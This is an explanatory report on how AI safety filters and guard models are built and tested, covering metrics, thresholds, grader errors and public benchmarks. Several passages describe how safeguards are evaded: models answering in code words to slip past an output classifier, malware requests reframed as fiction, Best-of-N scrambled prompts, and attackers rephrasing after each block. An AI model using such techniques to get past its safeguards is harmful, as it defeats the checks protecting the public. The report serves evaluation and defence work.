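# Independent testing standards for AI guardrail classifiers and safety filters

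## What safety filters are and where they sit

A safety filter is a classifier that reads what goes into an AI model, or what comes out of it, and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. It is separate from the model that produces the output, which is known in this field as the base model. The base model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A filter that is itself a language model is called a guard model. Companies also call safety filters "guardrails", "safeguards" or "safety classifiers", more or less interchangeably.

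Websites used filters to catch abusive comments before chatbots existed, but much more now depends on them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters around it. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the filters lifted in some areas, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities could do serious damage in areas like cybersecurity. The case for selling it to the public therefore depends largely on how well the filters work, and there is no agreed way to check that.

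### One request, from start to finish

According to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected apps. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

If the filter flags the request, the system reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of letting Fable 5 answer (biology requests go to Opus 5). The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the reply. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers using the API get only a stop signal unless they have set up a fallback. The weaker model also has filters, so the request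 can be blocked again. On Opus 5, Anthropic sends some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and blocks others.

If the input filter misses the request, the base model receives it and may refuse because of its training. If the model starts to write the exploit anyway, an output filter can still cut the answer off partway. Under Anthropic's billing rules, the customer pays for the text produced before the block.

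Some deployments screen only the input and others only the output, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also makes several of the guard models tested. Screening the input saves the cost of running the main model on blocked requests. Screening the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, but the system may have to hold text back while the check runs, and users notice the delay.

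*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) objects that by the time an outside filter checks a response, the attack has already succeeded. This seems too strong for a chatbot, because an attacker gains nothing from an answer that the filter blocks. The objection is stronger for agents, which run commands as they work, although a system can also hold back an agent's next command until a filter has checked it.

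### Trained refusals are a different thing

Refusals and filters are different safeguards, although the user sees much the same result from both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classes training a model to decline as "behavioral alignment", which changes the model itself, and filters as "detection and intervention", which works on the traffic to and from the model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes a similar distinction between model-level and deployment-level measures.

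Developers use both safety training and filters because neither is enough alone. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and that a model which refuses a blunt request may comply once someone rephrases it or breaks it into steps. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind works on filters because current training techniques are not robust enough. Combining safeguards in this way is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as the strategy developers are adopting, with safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

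An outsider who sends harmful requests to a finished product and gets no harmful answers cannot tell which layer prevented them, because the test measures all the layers together. The filter might be excellent, or it might be blocking nothing while the base model refuses every request. The Forum recommends testing controls individually to find the weak one, and in combination to see how the whole system behaves. Testing a filter individually generally requires the developer's cooperation.

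The other consequence is that a filter can change while the product keeps its name. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter on Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that hand-overs to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The change made any earlier measurement of the filter out of date, because a test result applies only to the version and setting tested.

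### The main designs

The oldest design still in wide use is the hosted moderation service, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's Moderation API. A customer sends text and gets back scores for a fixed set of categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers build such classifiers by labelling thousands of examples under a written policy and training on the labels. Because the classifier learns the policy only from these examples, a new rule requires retraining.

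Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Llama Guard*, found these services a poor fit for filtering chatbots because they enforced fixed policies, ran on small models and didn't distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI answers. They instead fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing one further) on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for testing. Llama Guard takes in a list of forbidden categories, a conversation and an instruction about which side to judge. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot replies that the user should steal one from the zoo. A filter that reads only questions would miss this, because only the answer is unsafe.

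Other companies built on the same plan, and their guard models differ in ways that matter to a tester:

- Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) judges one type of harm at a time and gives a probability where some earlier guard models gave only a yes or no, so that each customer can decide how suspicious is too suspicious.
- IBM's Granite Guardian, which Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe, also looks for answers that the supplied documents do not support. That is a problem of accuracy more than of danger.
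- Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content that reasonable policies would treat differently. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team trained a strict and a lenient version on differently balanced data and gave the label to items on which the two disagreed. One variant of Qwen3Guard checks text as the base model produces it, where earlier open guard models needed the complete answer.

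Meta trained Llama Guard on its own categories, but the model could already take new ones in its instructions. *AdaGuard* (2026) traces how later systems moved from predefined categories to free-form policies supplied at the moment of use. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, the developer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about both before giving a verdict. A gaming forum can ban talk of cheating the same day, without training anything. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total compute on this kind of safety reasoning. The design complicates testing because each test now measures a model and a policy together, so a good model will score poorly if the policy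 is badly written.

Some filters read the question and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call theirs an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that saw only the output. Attackers got past the output classifier by having the model answer in code words, which look much less harmless when read with the question that set up the code. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair. The team then reduced this by having a classifier that uses less computation read everything and pass roughly a tenth of the traffic to a better one. A flag from the first classifier doesn't affect the user because it leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

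The cheapest design does not read text at all. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form it multiplies the activations *x* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

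The system then combines the scores across tokens, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest. In a long document, averaging can hide one harmful paragraph. The probe adds almost no computation because the base model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues used a probe and sent only doubtful cases to a language model, which gave a lower error than the language model alone with about a fiftieth of the computation.

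In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compare a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI with a text-reading monitor based on the model Kimi K3. With both filters set to flag at most 5% of a collection of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the monitor caught 72.7%. Language models wrote the labels that the probe learned from, so some of that lead may be agreement with the labeller. Still, the result makes it hard to treat probes as only a first pass, despite their former reputation as low-compute, second-rate filters. Probes are also the hardest filters for an outsider to examine. Anyone can download Llama Guard and test it, but a probe works only with access to the internals of the particular model it was trained on.

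### Mistakes, thresholds and attacks

A miss is harmful content that the filter lets through, such as working ransomware that a user asked for. A false alarm is harmless content that the filter blocks, such as a student's question about how vaccines work.

Most filters produce a score and block anything that scores above a set threshold. If a nurse's question about overdoses scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and no setting avoids this trade-off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately blocking many requests that the company knows are probably benign. The company calls this range of blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

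A jailbreak is an input that gets a protected model to give help its safeguards should have stopped. For instance, a user whose request for malware fails might get the same code by saying it is a prop for a novel. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that searches for jailbreaks so that the developer learns of them first. In Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, for example, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat the filters.

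### Two jobs that need different tests

Much of the confusion about filters arises because the word is used for two jobs. One is general content moderation, which keeps a product civil and suitable for its audience. It covers a long list of mostly familiar harms, including harassment, sexual content, self-harm and profanity. Granite Guardian, for example, counts a request for swearwords to use on an annoying neighbour as harmful. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written policies for products with young users. As Artificial Analysis points out, a social platform can tolerate a few misses but loses customers if it blocks too much. Child safety and clinical tools need stricter standards, but a large, carefully labelled sample of ordinary traffic is a sensible test for most content moderation.

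Filters that block help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks are meant to prevent uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with the model than with the other tools they have. A single miss may matter a great deal. An attacker may also be skilled and willing to try for weeks, which a test using a fixed list of prompts cannot simulate.

Harmless requests are also harder to classify. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic uses the case to show how closely medical research can resemble harmful research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as exploit development, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. Fable 5's filter is meant to block the two riskiest groups, but it also stops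 a large share of low-risk dual-use requests. Security professionals write exploits as part of their job, and they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission. The text often includes neither fact, so even a filter that understood the text perfectly would get some of these cases wrong.

### Everyone's own terms

General benchmarks for AI models are little help in evaluating safety filters, because they measure whether a model can solve problems or write code, and a filter does neither. Artificial Analysis argues that a useful test has to measure misses, false alarms, delay and cost together, and says that no common standard for this exists.

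Developers define their own harm categories because there is no standard set. Inan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had made a sample set for this reason, and that filters trained on different categories were hard to compare. *ShieldGemma* described the same problem a year later and added that the same category name covers different things in different datasets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* described the problem again in 2025. Qwen3Guard's categories include copyright violation and politically sensitive topics, which ShieldGemma's six do not.

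Developers use even basic terms inconsistently. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian use "jailbreak" for a prompt that tries to manipulate the model, whether or not it works, while Anthropic uses it for a technique that gets past the safeguards. A filter could detect nearly all jailbreaks in the first sense and still be defeated by the few that count in the second. Anthropic's August 2026 post also uses "false positive" in two ways. It defines the term as a filter firing on content outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher is not an error under this definition. Elsewhere the post applies the term to legitimate biology users whose requests get blocked, which would include that researcher. A published false-alarm rate could look very different depending on which meaning the company used.

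In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one bypass was contributed to Fable 5 going offline for more than two weeks. A testing standard would have to cover how many harmful requests get through, how many harmless ones are blocked, and whether the inputs are tidy English test prompts or the long, multilingual, half-finished material that real users send. It would also have to cover who was attacking, with what skill and for how long, as well as how much money the protection costs and how much delay and refused work it causes. Someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and it matters whether that person works for the developer. The standard would also have to settle how much of this information is made public.

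## Counting missed harms and false alarms

Any test of a filter starts with a set of items that somebody has already labelled harmful or harmless. The tester runs the filter over the set and gets four counts. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the filter blocks, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. The other two counts are the misses, or false negatives (FN), and the false alarms, or false positives (FP). The standard scores are ratios of these counts:

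- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it lets through, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low.

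*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, treats a high F1 as a reliable sign that a filter blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. This seems too generous. The F1 formula omits true negatives and gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, a weighting hardly anyone would accept for a filter that guards against biological weapons.

Two filters can also have the same F1 but make different mistakes. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new guard model of that name with several general-purpose models. On users' requests, the new model had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%, but the new model flagged 11.6% of the safe requests and DeepSeek's flagged 8.6%. Since the DeepSeek model had fewer false alarms but a slightly lower F1, it must have missed more of the harmful requests. A customer choosing between them would need to see both kinds of error as well as the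 F1 scores.

Guard models sometimes return garbled output with no verdict, and a tester who drops those items makes the filter look better than it is. *Iris Content Guard* counts them as errors. A tester also can't measure false alarms on a test set with no harmless prompts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that the false-alarm rate is zero by definition on three of its four test sets, which contain only harmful prompts. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on those three.

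### Moving the threshold

Suppose a filter scores 100 harmful items and 1,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the usual pattern:

| Threshold | Harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 99.5% | 92% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 80% | 97% | 73% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 150 | 95% | 85% | 39% | 0.55 |

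Every row shows the same filter. F1 is highest in the middle row, but a company worried about nerve agents might reasonably pick the bottom row, and a company running a creative-writing app might pick the top one.

Researchers often set the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that this understates how well some of them can perform. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher ones. Changing the threshold barely affected Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a filter without special training. It tended to flag too much, and a customer could have done little to reduce its false alarms by raising the threshold.

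With a weak detector, reducing false alarms means missing many more unsafe conversations. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) includes a simple detector that looks for risky words. At settings where it caught about half of the unsafe conversations, it also flagged a large fraction of the harmless ones. Lowering false alarms to 4.9% reduced the share of unsafe conversations it caught to 18.1%.

Any filter can catch more harmful items by blocking more harmless ones, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. Suppose filter A catches 90% of harmful items and blocks 5% of harmless ones, while filter B catches 80% and blocks 0.5%. B could be the better filter on a more permissive setting, or it could be worse. To find out, the tester lowers B's threshold until B also blocks 5% of harmless items, then compares the share of harmful items each filter catches.

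The fixed false-alarm rate should be close to the one the product will use, because classifiers can rank differently at different rates. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that letting a classifier reason before giving a verdict can improve its overall accuracy but reduce its recall at very low false-alarm rates. The paper cites a precedent from privacy research, where some attacks meant to reveal whose data a model had trained on scored well on average accuracy but identified nobody at realistic thresholds. Researchers in that field now commonly report how much an attack detects at a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

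*Gate AI* (2026) compares a detector with its competitors by setting the detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false-alarm rate. The paper acknowledges that it chooses the threshold on the same items it then scores, which slightly inflates the result. It would be cleaner to set the threshold on one set of items and test on another. Where a competitor had published no false-alarm rate, the paper assumed 1%, so those comparisons are not really matched.

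Error rates can also be miscalculated. The code released with one system for checking AI agents estimated them by interpolating between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting the errors at the threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) counted the errors directly, and the false-alarm rate changed in 19 of 21 configurations. One configuration with a reported rate of 50% had actually blocked 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. If developers published the four raw counts, anyone could catch a mistake like this.

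A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per message or per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, a conversation of 50 messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The filter's rate per conversation is then almost 50 times its rate per message.

### When harm is rare

Most test sets contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / (95 + 1,000), or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

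When harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, a filter that is good by most standards can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds respectable in a research paper, but at that rate the filter would block about 10,000 of every million harmless requests, and fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the harmful requests it caught would have led to. The high share of false alarms also helps explain why some systems send flagged traffic to a second, better classifier before they refuse anything.

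F1 also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. The filter with the 0.1% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of about 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful, but its F1 on the million requests is about 0.16.

Less extreme differences in the mix still matter. Two of the public datasets that Artificial Analysis used are about 7% harmful (ToxicChat) and 44% harmful (XSTest). Imagine a filter with 90% recall and 95% specificity on both:

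- With 7% harmful, 1,000 items include 70 harmful ones. The filter catches 63, misses 7 and wrongly blocks about 46 of the 930 harmless ones. F1 is about 0.70.
- With 44% harmful, 1,000 items include 440 harmful ones. The filter catches 396, misses 44 and wrongly blocks 28 of the 560 harmless ones. F1 is about 0.92.

The filter itself has not changed. On the second mix, a filter that blocked everything would get an F1 score of about 0.61. An F1 score is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the share of harmful items in the test, and comparing F1 scores from different test sets is even less informative.

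Recall and specificity depend on which harmful and harmless items a test includes, though not on how many of each. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Claude Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and a tester could have got anything from 0% to 100% by choosing differently. The test also predates the retraining of the biology filter. To measure a general false-alarm rate, a test should use harmless items that resemble the product's real traffic. A separate rate on biology questions would be more useful to biologists.

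### How many test items a claim needs

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because the test may have been too small to find a miss. Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the tester tries *n* independent harmful items. The chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one where this chance is 5%:

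(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A clean run on 300 items supports "under 1%" with 95% confidence, and a clean run on 3,000 supports "under 0.1%". A tester who sees one miss needs 473 items instead of 300 to claim "under 1%".

The same rule applies to false alarms. The anonymous Fable 5 test found no blocks among 45 questions in the three safest subjects, which supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate there is below about 7%. It also reports as a finding that the filter blocked biology questions more often than virology questions (15 of 15 against 11 of 15). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The 600 harmless prompts in the *Distillation Recipe* paper could, at best, support a claim of "under 0.5%". They could not establish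 the 0.1% rate in the example above, because a filter with that rate would wrongly block fewer than one of them on average.

Three hundred rewordings of 30 questions count as far fewer than 300 independent items, since a filter that catches one version will probably catch the others. Testers also often fail to report uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticizes the usual practice in AI testing of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead is statistically significant. The *Distillation Recipe* paper did give uncertainty intervals, and several apparent differences between its strongest models fell within them.

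A more serious limit is that the 3/*n* rule assumes future harmful requests come from the same source as the test items. This is roughly true for ordinary moderation, where most people who type something abusive aren't studying the filter, but it doesn't hold for attackers. Even guessing at random, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting something past a filter with a 0.1% miss rate in 1,000 independent tries. Real attackers do better than random because they see what gets blocked and change it. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%.

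A claim about an attacker has to be about the effort needed to get past the safeguards. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out an argument of this kind. A developer has red teamers attack the safeguards, estimates how much work it takes to get past them, and feeds that estimate into a model of uplift.

### Who decides what was harmful

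Every formula so far assumes that the labels are correct. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Scoring this requires a label for the right behavior on each input, and at scale another AI model usually provides those labels.

Searching for missed harms by hand is expensive. In the example with a million requests, the filter let through 998,905, including the five misses. A person reading those at random would go through about 200,000 for each miss. Automated graders make the search affordable, but their mistakes end up in the results.

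*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how large those mistakes can be. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to attack four models that anyone can download. The five attack methods ranged from simply asking to Best-of-N, the most laborious, which tries up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of a request. An automated grader called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of those from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or above as harmful.

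People judged 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Nearly four in five of the apparent successes were therefore false alarms by the grader.

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the answers, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. For JailJudge, another of the four, the probability that a random harmful answer scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

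Grading errors can reverse a test's conclusion. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision. An attack that produces thousands of answers gives the grader thousands of chances to make a mistake, and a standard test counts the attack as successful if the grader flags just one answer.

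Adding more graders doesn't solve this, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. On answers that the other three graders had all misjudged, one grader's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. The researchers suggest keeping only the 41 types of request that graders handle best, but this raises average accuracy to just 70% and leaves the difficult requests untested.

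The paper's title somewhat overstates its evidence. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample leaves out most of the easy refusals, which most graders would get right, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often graders miss harm. The four graders also date from around 2024, and the attacked models are small by current standards, so a frontier model might grade much better. But two of the four graders, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are guard models, the type of system that a testing standard would have to assess.

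Graders can also miss harmful answers. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model often used as a grader, was right about half the time on Arabic answers and caught only about 22% of those marked unsafe. A tester relying on it would have concluded that the models were safe.

Human labels have limits too. *Coin Flip* checked 90 of the labels it had paid for and agreed with 95% of them. That is accurate enough to show that graders are bad, but not to establish a miss rate of 0.1%. If 5% of the labels on 3,000 harmful items are wrong, there are 150 errors, and a tester looking for three misses would have to recheck every apparent miss by hand. The labellers also scored whether the model went along with the request and ignored whether its instructions would work, so a recipe that could never produce a weapon still counted as harmful. That makes sense for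 testing refusals, but much less for estimating uplift.

### When the answer key is another classifier

Anthropic faced the labelling problem on its own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has run on Claude models since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation and state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. The monitor is not strictly a safety filter, because the base model is assessing itself, but missed harms and false alarms are counted the same way.

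On Fable 5, at a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can differ a lot from recall.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 624 of those 800, or 78%. The calculation leaves out the other 200, so the published figure would be 78% whether self-assessment catches all of them (a true recall of 82%) or none (62%).

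The same problem affects the false-alarm rate, where it can make the monitor look worse than it is. When self-assessment correctly flags something that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. This seems to happen in practice, as Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), adds that more than half of the offending organisations that self-assessment exposed had set off no other safety alarm in the previous month.

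The training makes agreement harder to interpret. According to the article, Anthropic taught Claude to do these assessments with examples from Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had the company's safety policies in its instructions. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a second article on the site, reports that Claude was also rewarded in training for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. To the extent that the reference classifier resembles Mythos Preview, a high score partly measures how well Claude has learned to copy that model, including its blind spots. In the most striking result, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. Larger models probably understand harm better, but they are also better at imitation, so the same doubt applies to this increase.

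One experiment counts against pure imitation. The researchers removed all examples of one category, either cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that Claude's recall on the missing category hardly fell. Claude must have been applying a broader notion of harm, though it might still share that notion with the reference classifier.

A reader quoted by 凤凰网 objected that 1% of Claude's traffic is a lot of innocent people. In the earlier example of a million requests, self-assessment with 78% recall would flag 78 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each flag blocked someone. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and passes the worst cases to human staff, so a single stray flag matters much less than a cluster.

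Anthropic also tried using self-assessment to block conversations in real time. In a test with 24 forbidden tasks, this reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learned from each block what to rephrase. When the monitor ran without alerting attackers, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts.

Human reviewers could settle part of the question about the 78% by reading a random sample of the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree and judging which classifier was right in each. This would be a manageable amount of work. To count harm that both classifiers miss, reviewers would also have to read conversations that neither flagged, nearly all of which would be harmless.

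## Public benchmarks for guard models

A company choosing a guard model rarely has thousands of labelled requests of its own, so it looks at public benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled items with scoring rules, and anyone can run it on any filter. Benchmarks differ in where the items come from, who labelled them and how the tester set up each model, and these choices all affect the rankings.

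### Choosing the items and labelling them

Bassani and Sanchez (2024) built the *GuardBench* benchmark at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They looked at more than 100 public datasets, kept 35 and added five of their own. They left out any dataset that an automated tool had labelled, and they left out posts from social networks because people write differently to a chatbot than to each other. They also excluded jailbreak prompts but kept the plain harmful requests underlying them.

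*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 items from four sources, including RealToxicityPrompts, which Bassani and Sanchez had rejected because of its automated labels. A guard model can do well on such items by agreeing with the older classifier that labeled them. For *CircleGuardBench*, the company White Circle had three AI models judge each answer and removed the answers on which the models disagreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but the removed answers were probably the hard ones, so filters will look better than they are.

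Each dataset has its own harm categories. Bassani and Sanchez found no generally accepted list to map them onto, so they reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe". Some of the conversions are debatable. One dataset grades conversations on five steps from "casual" to "needs intervention", and they counted only the two most severe as unsafe, which made "probably needs caution" safe. When several people had labelled an item, Bassani and Sanchez used the majority label and counted ties as safe. In another dataset, an item is unsafe if it falls into any of 14 categories, which include terrorism but also "controversial topics, politics". A filter's score on that dataset doesn't show whether it missed terrorism or politics.

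Nineteen of the 40 datasets contain only unsafe items, so they can measure recall but not false alarms. Bassani and Sanchez warn against judging a model's quality from good results on those sets alone.

They also used software to translate about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers checked around 100 prompts per language and rated the translations above four out of five on average. The translations test whether a filter can process German, but they contain none of the slang, slurs or local subjects that a German user might bring up.

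### Setting up each model

Guard models take input in different formats, and a model given the wrong format can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Testers usually address this by running each model as its developer documents. Artificial Analysis did this in its 2026 comparison with NVIDIA, which covered 15 models. Some, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, have a built-in template, and developers publish templates for others. Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard take a policy supplied by the customer, so Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for each. It gave two general-purpose models a short instruction to act as classifiers.

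This is reasonable, but it means that Artificial Analysis scored the models against the same labels even though their instructions defined unsafe content somewhat differently. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. NVIDIA's published template for one of its models lists sexual content and profanity as unsafe. The instruction for Granite Guardian lists jailbreak attempts as something to block, but the one for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't mention them.

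An experiment in the GuardBench paper suggests that the wording of a filter's policy matters a lot. Bassani and Sanchez used Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, as a filter with the policy its developer recommends. They then gave it the policy written for MD-Judge, a guard model that another team had made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B. The two policies covered similar content in different words. With MD-Judge's policy, Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.67. Mistral improved on most datasets and often beat MD-Judge, though on one dataset its recall fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Much of the apparent benefit of MD-Judge's special training came from better instructions.

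When a model using its developer's own template beats a model using a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote, the policy may explain some of the gap. Artificial Analysis calls its comparison exploratory and published every prompt in full, so a developer who thinks the wording hurt its model's score can rerun the test with better wording.

### Averages and rankings

Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

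- 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, a mixture of synthetic and human-written requests.
- 5,083 came from ToxicChat, whose prompts real people typed into a public chatbot demo.
- 450 came from XSTest, a hand-written set in which many safe prompts contain alarming words.

The headline score is the average of a model's F1 on each dataset, with equal weight. Artificial Analysis chose equal weights to keep ToxicChat from dominating. ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts but a third of the score, so one XSTest prompt counts roughly 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. As a result, a third of the score depends on 450 deliberately tricky XSTest prompts that are nothing like normal traffic. The comparison also shows recall and specificity separately for each dataset.

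The comparison also measured delay, which most academic benchmarks ignore. Artificial Analysis timed each model on 450 of the prompts, one request at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. It ran nearly all the models on its own servers. OpenAI's moderation model is available only over the internet, so its time includes the network round trip and isn't comparable with the others. Timing single requests also doesn't show how a filter performs when thousands of people use it at once.

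GuardBench has a public leaderboard, which in October 2025 listed 15 models. These are some of the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Place | Average | English prompts | English answers | German prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B (IBM) | 2 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 5 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
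| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 9 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| MD-Judge (OpenSafetyLab) | 11 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 14 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 61.3 | 72.2 |

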